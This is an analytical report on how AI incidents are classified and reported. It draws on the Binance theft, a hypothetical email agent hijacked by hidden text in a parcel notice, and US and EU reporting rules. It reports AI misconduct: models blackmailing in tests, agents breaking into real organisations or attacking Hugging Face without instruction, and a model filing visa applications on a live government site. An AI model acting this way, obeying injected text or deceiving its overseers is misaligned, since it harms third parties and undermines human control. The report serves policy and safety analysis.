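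The 13 documents seem to offer little guidance on misalignment, as they rarely include measures to align models with human values. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is or how many firms use it. Its collection also stops in 2025, and most of the documents are written for developers of advanced models, so a small firm like Anna's would find little in them about its own choices.

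### Wrong diagnoses and wrong remedies

There is little evidence that wrong labels have led anyone to install the wrong safeguard. Some of it is gaps in written rules, such as the one in OpenAI's framework that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, but such gaps don't show that anyone misjudged the cause of an incident.

The clearest example of a mismatched remedy arose within a single category, misalignment. Anthropic trained two models it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios that resembled its blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations far from the training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way. The company had correctly labelled the problem as misalignment but treated a broad weakness as a narrow one, a mistake it could not have identified from any of the classifications by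 cause. Kutasov and colleagues still think such direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak.

A dispute over a label arose after Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz says the company later retreated from this position. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

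A better barrier around the test would fix a misconfiguration, but misaligned goals would call for different training. Both could be needed, because the faulty barrier explains how the models reached real computers but not why they carried on after that. The dispute doesn't show that Anthropic chose a wrong safeguard. The company examined the models' conduct as well as the set-up, and it searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious.

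Anna's employer might say it doesn't need to settle such questions. If a second person must approve anything her agent sends outside the firm, that person has a chance to stop the stalker's order, the misread request and the parcel notice. This follows Rescorla's advice to limit the damage whatever the cause. It is also the best reply to the worry about blurred categories, because a firm with tight permissions and a careful approver loses little when it gets the cause wrong.

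An approval step needs a different design for each cause of a leak, because the right approver differs. If a firm considers only mistakes, it will naturally ask the user to confirm, since the user knows best what he meant, but this does nothing to stop a stalker who is the user. A firm that considers only stalkers might send every request to a manager, who would soon be approving hundreds a day without reading them. A firm that overlooks one cause may not notice until that cause produces a leak.

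Barriers also fail, as the one around Anthropic's tests did. The models in those tests ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. This is standard practice, because testers can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. Anthropic designed those safeguards mainly with malicious users in mind, but they might also have stopped a model that was attacking a real company while believing it was still in a simulation.

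## Can the cause of an incident be established, and what does the law ask?

Anthropic had transcripts of its models' break-ins, and critics still disputed its account of the cause. Most people who classify an incident have much less evidence, such as a newspaper article, a company's statement, or perhaps the harmful picture or email itself. They rarely see what someone typed into the system or what its developer knew before releasing it.

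The main practical objection to classifying incidents by cause is that an investigator may be unable to tell a misused product from a malicious one, even if the scheme is sound in theory. Hoffmann's data give some idea of how often that happens.

### A sample of 200 incidents

Hoffmann tested her six mechanisms on 200 incidents drawn at random from the AI Incident Database. She linked 89 to AI failure, by far the most common mechanism. In 48 incidents, she could not determine whether a user had misused an ordinary system or a developer had built a system to do harm. An incident could have several mechanisms, so her totals do not add up to 200.

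Whether that is a good result depends on what the labels are for. Someone who only wants to separate deliberate harm from accidents can still use the 48 cases, nearly a quarter of the sample, because somebody meant harm under either label. A government deciding whether to ban certain apps or to make ordinary image generators safer cannot use them. Hoffmann asks whether more people are now building harmful systems or more users are abusing ordinary ones, and says she would need better data to answer this.

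She takes the 89 failures as a sign that organisations keep using AI for jobs it cannot yet do reliably. That is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence about today's agents because many of her examples involve older, single-purpose systems, such as the software that set home-care hours in Arkansas. The figure also doesn't distinguish mistakes from misalignment or show that AI failure was the only cause in any of the 89 cases.

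With 200 random cases, the share of AI failures in the whole database is probably within about seven percentage points of the sample's 44.5%. The larger uncertainty is how well the database represents the world.

### What reporters notice

The database relies on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. She suspects that it underrepresents integration harm compared with misuse.

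Suppose that in one year criminals clone the voices of 100 celebrities, while scheduling software disrupts the lives of 10,000 shop workers. If journalists report one in five of the cloned voices and one in 500 of the disrupted schedules, the database will gain 20 incidents of each kind. The two problems will look equally common, although disrupted schedules were a hundred times as common as cloned voices. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong ratio.

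Some entries record a single event, while others cover several related events because a journalist reported them in one story. A count of entries therefore doesn't show how many people each mechanism has hurt.

Journalists also choose which cause to emphasise. Coverage of the largest theft in the history of cryptocurrency blamed AI in several incompatible ways.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea has rejected the accusation.

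Binance published the initial findings of its investigation on November 3. The fullest summaries are Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). According to Binance, the attack began in June, when an engineer on its wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had already found out who worked on the team.

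In September they posed as recruiters and interviewed a second engineer for an invented job. They asked the engineer to download an "assignment" to a work computer, and it installed malware that the computer's security tools did not recognise. On October 20, working from that computer, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the machines of the first engineer and a third. The first engineer's machine held a token that could be used to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers used the stolen credentials on the third engineer's computer to start the theft. Unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours.

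Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI." He says none of the other steps required a model: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

Segal's list supports his claim that the hackers could have managed those steps without AI, but it doesn't show that they did. The fake recruiter won the engineer's trust with personal photos and videos. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, suggests that these may have been made with AI but acknowledges that Binance's findings leave this unclear. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead emphasized that AI was helping attackers, in remarks to the Oxford Union reported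 by Ingham (2026) in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*.

Speed is not good evidence of AI either. The thieves or their associates moved the stolen money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Greig quotes Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, who thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent.

### Filing the theft under Homeland Security's types

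Finance is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) guidelines apply to this kind of case. Each of the three types in the guidelines fits some possible account of what happened on October 20.

If the hackers used the AI tool to spread from one computer to two more, this was an attack using AI. The definition does not specify whose AI must be used. If they tampered with the tool or tricked it into ignoring its restrictions, they also attacked an AI system. And if the tool gave any engineer a way into colleagues' computers, Binance had a failure in design and implementation before the hackers arrived.

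Nobody outside the investigation can tell which of these versions is right, because the published accounts do not explain what the tool did. It may have obeyed an ordinary order from what looked like an engineer's account, as Anna's agent obeyed the stalker. The hackers may have had to jailbreak it. Or they may have used it only to send a file, in which case its AI had little to do with the theft. Hoffmann's method would then exclude the case, because it requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm.

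Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The rebuild may mean the tool had too much access, but a careful company would rebuild anything an intruder had used.

On the published evidence, "attack using AI" is the safest of the three labels, but it is not very helpful because it groups the theft with AI-written phishing emails. Segal's description would be more useful to an exchange trying to prevent a repeat, because it points to the permissions of the exchange's own tools.

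### Five days, three accounts

Binance's explanation changed as it investigated. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, Binance said that a single engineer's laptop might be involved and did not mention AI. On October 31 the chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went. By then the company had found what it called "additional points of breach". The AI tool appeared in the November 3 findings.

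Two days later, Landymore's headline blamed the theft on employees who were "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write software. The basis was that the first engineer had wanted to install an AI coding tool in June. But the infection came from the tampered copy of Homebrew, and the hackers got their main foothold through the job interview in September. A researcher who relied on the headline would record careless use of AI by staff, while one who relied on Zhao would record criminals' use of AI, and one who relied on Segal would record the use of a company's own AI against it.

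Investigators have learned much more about the stolen money than about the AI tool. Elliptic traced the money through about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions. Within two weeks, the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, according to Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*. Cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record, but only Binance and the people it chooses can examine its internal logs, some of which the hackers may have deleted.

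People may also withhold evidence. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake can report it only by admitting to having looked for another job on a company laptop. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report, and he expects disclosures to come late and incomplete until they do.

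The theft therefore supports a limited version of the objection. Investigators could tell that an outsider had attacked Binance, which ruled out an accident, but they could not quickly determine the AI's role, which is what someone classifying AI incidents most needs to know.

### What developers must report in California and New York

Hoffmann proposes filling the gaps in press coverage with a mandatory reporting system that collects details of the AI involved. Lawmakers have started to build such systems, though mostly for the largest developers.

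California's frontier AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition has four parts, which cover different causes and do not all require the same level of harm.

One part covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, which is a system attack. Another covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", which is normally a model failure. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which can include harm from misuse. The last covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This part doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but the deception must show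 a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

Whether a developer has to report a death can therefore depend on the cause. The developer must report it if a model escapes its operator's control and kills one person. But if a user jailbreaks the same model and follows its advice to poison one person, the death probably falls outside all four parts.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It has no separate field for the cause, but a developer will usually have to name one to explain why the incident qualifies. The reports are confidential,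 and the Office will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

Singhal objects that the clause on deception mentions only the person running a test, and leaves out whoever prompted, deployed or configured the model. That is fair, though the clause on stolen weights plainly involves a human thief. His objection would be easy to meet without changing the definition, by adding a question to the form about who gave the model its instructions and permissions.

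New York's RAISE Act originally named more causes. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the list of "safety incidents" included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the theft or malicious use of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of a model. These events counted even if no one had been hurt, provided they gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it largely into line with California's law, including the term "critical safety incident". The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

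New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Neither state's law would have applied to Binance, an exchange that doesn't develop frontier models, but the theft shows how such a deadline can make a report less accurate. Seventy-two hours after the first transfer, Binance had not yet publicly mentioned its AI tool. A report filed then would have described a hacked laptop. Short deadlines help warn others, but counting incidents by cause also requires the later corrections.

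### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. It is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, misuse and attacks on the system can count.

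For high-risk systems, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

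The Act also protects the evidence. A provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. California's law has no comparable rule. Binance was right to rebuild its AI tool quickly, since the hackers had used it, but a rebuilt tool is poor evidence of what the old one did. Under a rule like the EU's, a company in that position would have to notify the authorities before rebuilding, and would be wise to keep a copy of the old tool.

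The amendment of July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. It also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty has little to apply to until they take effect.

The amendment left in place a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Under the voluntary code of practice, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involves its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

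The five-day limit covers both the theft of model weights, which is a system attack, and a model copying out its own weights, which is a model failure. The provider therefore doesn't have to decide which one happened before reporting. Under the code, the provider is expected to describe the chain of events at the start and later provide a root-cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind those outputs, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

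| Law | Causes it names | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Theft of or tampering with weights, loss of control, deception by the model; misuse only if catastrophic | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | Largely as in California | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Malfunction, but other causes count | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
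| EU, most capable models | As above; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | Since August 2, 2025 |

The code's approach suits what happened at Binance better than a single report would. It might also apply to a similar theft. If thieves stole billions with the help of a company's internal tool that ran on a signatory's model, the model would have led indirectly to serious harm to property, and the signatory would have to report it. In California, the same theft would probably not qualify if the thieves directed the tool at every step, because the model would not have acted without meaningful human oversight.

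These rules all cover harms far larger than Anna's. If her firm is in the EU, ordinary data protection law is more relevant. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the "accidental or unlawful" loss or disclosure of personal data, and it generally gives the firm 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator. Since the definition covers both accidents and deliberate acts, the firm would probably have to report the leak whichever of the three stories was true.

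### When the cause decides who pays

Mistakes about reporting duties do fairly little harm, since a company in doubt can report anyway. Errors matter more for liability, because somebody has to pay. Singhal notes that California's law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes, but penalises developers who fail to report.

A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. If the draft became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

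In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. If a customer had ordered the same attack, it would be misuse, and the developer could argue that somebody intended it. Under a liability rule that depends on this distinction, the developer would have a financial reason to find a human instruction, and the victim would have a reason to deny that there was one. Because the developer holds most of the logs, the rule would also need to give victims a way to obtain them, or a presumption in their favour when the logs are missing.

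The word "unintended" would be harder to apply to hijacked agents. The sender of the parcel notice intended the leak, but Anna and the developer did not. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer and the user, the developer would be liable for a leak the sender caused. If it means unintended by anyone, the developer would avoid liability because the sender intended the leak, even if the developer had ignored warnings about hidden instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA took the second approach when they excluded hijacked agents from their definition of a control incident. That works for classifying incidents, but as a liability rule it would be generous to developers.

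How the cause is classified would matter less in other disputes. Nobody had intended Anthropic's models to attack real organisations, whether the break-ins resulted from a misconfiguration or from misaligned goals.

Courts do not always need to settle on a single cause or label for an incident before deciding who is liable. Singhal points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury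 and the destruction of private property or data, so it may not help someone whose letters have only been leaked.

### The ban on nudification apps

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Hoffmann classes nudification apps as harm by design.

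The ban covers both the product and its use. As the European Parliament described the agreement in May 2026, companies may not market an AI system whose purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards against making such images. Deployers also may not use AI systems to make them.

The rule on safeguards avoids much of the difficulty with Hoffmann's 48 unassigned incidents. An inspector who finds a fake nude online may never learn whether it came from an app built for that purpose or a general one with poor safeguards. But she can test the products on the market and act against both kinds. The distinction matters again when a company defends itself, because the maker of a general image generator can argue that its safeguards were reasonable, while the maker of an app built to undress people can't use that defence.

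The AI Act's ban covers "use", but private users are not deployers under the Act, so someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is largely outside the ban. Prosecutors need criminal law for such cases. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to produce such images and publish them without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

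## What a shared classification would need

A classification shared by inspectors, prosecutors, engineers and statisticians has to record the facts each of them needs, and different people have to apply it in the same way. For example, an inspector enforcing the EU's ban on nudification apps and a prosecutor charging the person responsible for one fake nude may start from the same picture but need different facts about it. The label "misuse" is not enough for either of them.

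### Why the MIT repository has two taxonomies

The largest attempt to merge existing classifications is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers collected documents that classify AI risks, copied out the risks and tried to sort them into one scheme. By March 2025 they had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

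They took the most suitable existing classification, sorted risks into it and changed it whenever something did not fit. A single scheme proved hard to build because the documents dealt with different questions. Some explained how, when or why AI becomes dangerous, but said little about particular harms. Others listed hazards and harms, such as false information or biased decisions, without exploring their causes. A broad category such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" does not fit naturally in the same list as "Noisy Training Data".

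Slattery and colleagues therefore built a taxonomy for each question. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. They developed it from an earlier list of risks from language models that had no categories for model failures, attacks on AI systems or weak governance. Misuse and model failure now each have their own domain, while attacks on AI systems share one with privacy.

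Neither taxonomy alone would reliably separate Anna's three cases. The causal taxonomy gives the stalker's order and the parcel notice the same code, because in both a human acted intentionally after deployment. The domain taxonomy can separate these two by putting the stalker's order under malicious actors and the parcel notice under attacks. But it also has a subdomain for leaks of private information, and a coder could reasonably put all three cases there. The causal code would still distinguish the misread request, but the stalker's order and the parcel notice would have the same codes in both taxonomies.

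Each causal field also has an "Other" option, which Slattery and colleagues used for 20% of risks when recording who or what causes them, 31% for intent and 25% for timing, partly because they count a risk that involves both humans and AI as "Other". This rule matters little in a catalogue of documents, but it would lose information about real incidents with combined causes. If the stalker wrote the parcel notice himself and a poorly trained agent obeyed it, the scheme would record the cause only as "Other".

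### Lists for policymakers, auditors and governments

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng and colleagues (2024), draws its categories from rules instead of research. They read, line by line, eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies, and found 314 kinds of risk. They arranged these in four levels, from four broad groups down to individual prohibitions.

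Most of the company policies restrict what users may do, so AIR 2024 is largely a list of misuse. Its security section has the familiar headings of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but they mainly cover attacks that people use AI to carry out on other systems. The parcel notice, an attack on the AI system itself, has no obvious place there. AIR 2024 also uses "misuse" in yet another sense, because its heading "Operational Misuses" includes automated decisions and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems.

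Zeng and colleagues left out the company frameworks with capability thresholds because they wanted categories that companies legally prohibit. Two companies can prohibit the same broad category but forbid different things within it. Every company they studied prohibits harassment, for example, but no company's policy covers more than six of the 11 subtypes of harassment in AIR 2024.

The auditing firm Eticas sorts risks by how an auditor would test for them. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) split a risk if assessing it requires two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. The July 2026 version has ten categories and 70 subcategories. Attacks and misuse share the category "Security and Misuse", while unintentional failures fall under "Reliability", because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different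 disciplines".

The grouping works for the stalker and the parcel notice, which go into separate subgroups of the same category. But the misread request could go under either reliability or Eticas's category for agents, where one example is an agent that reads too much into an instruction.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues show how a category can lead to a test, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses from its context in none of the trials when the prompt included no example of a model doing so, in 51% of trials with one example, and in 84% with three. Eticas grades a system on its worst result because the average, 45%, would hide that the model reliably refused only the weakest attempt, the prompt with no example.

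In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's proposed form for reporting incidents. They compared four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database. From 88 possible questions they kept ten that appeared in at least three of the resources, and they added 19 others. Only seven of the 29 questions are mandatory, and these do not include the date, the country or the name of the AI system.

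One mandatory question asks how the AI system relates to the incident. The person reporting it can tick several answers, which handles combined causes well. But one of the answers is "overreliance and intentional misuse", so a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis is recorded under the same answer as the stalker. No answer covers an attack on the system. Someone reporting the parcel notice would have to choose "direct cause", which the OECD describes as a malfunction or erroneous output, or "other". An optional question about wrongful use has room for a short explanation, but the ticked answers alone would not show how many incidents were attacks.

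| Proposal | What it sorts | Misuse | System attacks | Model failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks in published documents | Own domain | With privacy | Own domain |
| Zeng and colleagues | Risks in laws and company policies | Most of the list | Hardly covered | A few categories |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Risks an auditor can test | With attacks | With misuse | Under reliability or agents |
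| Perset and colleagues | Reported incidents | With overreliance | No answer of their own | Several answers |

### Six facts instead of one label

A reporting form could also ask for the facts people use to classify an incident as misuse, a failure or an attack, instead of asking for the classification itself. Six facts seem to matter most, including the three used earlier to tell jailbreaks from prompt injection.

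| Field | The stalker's order | The misread request | The parcel notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and with what intent? | An administrator, to harm Anna | Anna, who meant no harm; the agent's aim is unknown | An outsider, to steal her mail |
| Where did the input enter? | An authorised user's instruction | An authorised user's instruction | Hidden text in an incoming email |
| Which component failed? | The firm's access rules | The model's reading of the request | The separation between mail and instructions |
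| Whose rules were broken? | The firm's | Anna's wishes, and perhaps an unwritten rule of the firm | Anna's and the firm's, and often the provider's |
| What harm followed? | A stalker has her letters | An auditor has her letters | A thief has her letters |
| Who could have prevented it? | The firm | The developer and the firm | The agent's builder and the firm |

The input field separates the parcel notice from the other two cases and indicates a need for a barrier between incoming mail and the forwarding tool. The intent field separates the stalker from Anna, who used the same channel, and shows whether the user's own confirmation is enough or a second person has to approve. The firm can see from the components field that a better model would not have protected Anna from the stalker.

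The harm is nearly the same in all three columns, so it doesn't help much in choosing a safeguard. It matters more for the clean-up, since an auditor will probably delete the letters if Anna asks. The last field always contains the firm's name, which is a good argument for the cap on forwarded messages.

Such a record would let organisations keep their own definitions. NIST, NSA and CISA could find control incidents by searching for cases in which nobody had told the agent to break its operator's rules. Vassilev and colleagues could search for cases that involved an attacker. If either definition changed, researchers could apply the new one to old records, which they couldn't do from the old labels alone.

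In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, divided incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse. He noted that misuse of a hosted model becomes a security incident if the model was not supposed to fulfil the request. The same fraudulent request would therefore change from misuse to a security incident once the provider forbade it. In a record with separate fields, only the entry for broken rules would change. McGregor also called for common data fields.

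A single label can also leave out somebody who should act. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and gave each one a primary failure mode. In one example, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial nudification app on photographs of girls at their school. The primary failure mode is malicious use, which accurately describes what the pupils did but leaves out the company that sold the app. Hoffmann would also classify the case as harm by design, which covers the company. Jiao and colleagues mention the unrestricted tool as a contributing failure, but don't include contributing failures in their counts.

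### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent case that shows how the record would work when people might dispute the cause. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

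Someone who had to choose one label could call this a mistake, because the model may not have understood that the form was real. If the model knew and went ahead anyway, it might be misalignment. It might also be a flaw in the test, which should not have let the model reach a live government site. Most of the record is easier to fill in. The input was an ordinary test task, and nobody told the model to use the real site. The practice form failed, and so did whatever should have kept the model away from the live one. The harm was small, and Anthropic could have prevented it. Only the model's aim remains unknown, and the test can be repaired without that information.

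Hoefer argues that a shared factual record will make AI harms easier for people to deal with. The US government may soon have to decide what such a record contains. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the process. Perset and colleagues warn that aligning reporting systems after countries have built them would be costly.

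### Blank fields and convenient answers

Adding questions to an incident report form makes it more work to complete, and a small firm may decide to report nothing. The OECD made most questions optional to reduce this work, but people then leave many blank. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that some existing databases already lack the detail needed for a thorough analysis.

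Sometimes the information needed to classify an incident isn't available. Jiao and colleagues could not categorize the harm to the individual child in 112 of their incidents, or about 8%. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes an early classification of the database in which the severity of harm is unclear in 16 of 99 cases. Intent is probably even harder to determine. If 34 of 100 reports describe intentional harm, 35 describe unintentional harm and 31 leave the field blank, the true share of intentional harm could be anything from 34% to 65%. A form can reduce this problem a little by offering separate options for "unknown" and "not investigated".

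Companies may also choose the answer that suits them, such as reporting that a test environment failed rather than that their model did. Separate fields make this somewhat harder, because a company that blames the environment still has to say what the model did and who told it to do so, or leave those fields visibly blank. Outsiders would still need to see the logs to check any of the six answers.

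The last field has a different weakness because it records a judgement about who could have prevented a leak, rather than a fact such as where an instruction entered. That judgement may be the main dispute in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers would probably advise it to leave the field empty. It seems better to ask the reporting company only for the facts and have an investigator add the judgement later.

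### Would two people fill in the same form alike?

The form's results are of little use for counting if the answers depend on who filled it in. Researchers test this by having two people, known as coders, fill it in for the same incidents, then comparing their answers before the coders discuss them. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree, but this overstates the form's reliability because two coders who guessed would also agree on some cases.

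Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the share of cases on which the coders agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into misuse, model failure and system attack, and agree on 70. Both put 50% of the incidents in one category, 30% in another and 20% in the last. If they assigned categories at random in these proportions, they would both choose the largest category for 25% of incidents (0.5 × 0.5), the middle one for 9% and the smallest for 4%, so they would agree on 38% by chance. Kappa, the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved, is (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52. This is "moderate" on the common scale of Landis and Koch. *SoK* (2026), a study of cybersecurity incident response, also cites this scale.

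Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people coded 300 records of responses to AI incidents. They agreed on about 97% of records when judging whether a record involved an investigation, and on about the same share when judging whether it involved protections against conflicts of interest. Kappa was 0.88 for investigations but only 0.17 for conflicts of interest. Both coders applied the conflict-of-interest label to the same record just once, and in nine other cases only one of them applied it, so nearly all of their agreement was on records that plainly had nothing to do with the subject.

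In a study by Jiao and colleagues, two coders independently classified a random sample of 150 AI incidents. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. For whether a case carried a plausible worst-case risk, kappa was 0.58. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80 and tentative ones at least 0.67, so the result for failure modes only just supports tentative conclusions. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, which depends on intent.

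People can classify incidents much more consistently when they have good evidence and a rulebook. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers assigned the root causes of failures in running AI services to four technical categories. When they relabelled 31 of the incidents, kappa was 0.89. The sample was small, and none of the categories required judging a person's motives, but the result suggests that thin press reports and vague rules account for some of the disagreement elsewhere.

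In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two coders classified incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement averaged an alpha of 0.94 but was only 0.43 for the category of AI recruitment, because one coder counted software that fires people as recruitment and the other counted it as supervision. A sentence in the instructions saying which category such software belongs to would have settled this.

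Security incidents are harder to compare, because coders often give each one several tags. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) measures overlap by dividing the number of tags two coders share by the number of different tags they used between them. Three coders averaged 0.71 on five incidents, while ChatGPT's overlap with human coders was about 0.55. Language models have improved a great deal since then. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a tracker that now uses a language model to rate incidents, and says the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The initiative has not yet published the figures, so both levels of agreement could be only moderate.

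None of these figures measures agreement on the division into misuse, model failure and system attack. A record with six fields would need a separate test for each field. If two coders agreed on 85% of the entries in every field, and agreement in one field did not depend on the others, they would fill in the whole record identically only 38% of the time. The record could still be as useful as a single label with 70% agreement, because a statistician who wants to know where instructions entered the system can use that field and ignore disagreements about intent.

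High agreement also doesn't prove that the coders are right. Two people who read the same headline about Binance employees "vibe coding" might agree perfectly on the wrong cause. Agreement can be low because the sources differ. According to *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), experts ranked prompt injection as the top risk, but it came twelfth in incident data. A version of kappa for comparing rankings was only 0.20, with so much uncertainty that the agreement could be due to chance. The experts may have overrated the danger, or journalists may find hidden instructions harder to notice than a chatbot's false statement.

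### The case for extending what exists

Many organisations would rather not have a new scheme. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) review more than 80 comments on CAISI's request for information about agents. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, CSET and several trade associations wanted supplements explaining how to apply those frameworks to agents rather than a parallel system.

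The argument is strongest for incident responders. If a hospital's AI agent leaks patient records, the hospital needs one team with one plan, and its security staff already know NIST's guidance. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces that guidance back to 1991, with the latest revision in 2025. If staff had to learn a separate procedure for AI, they would have to determine whether AI was involved before they knew which procedure to follow, and Binance took days to determine that.

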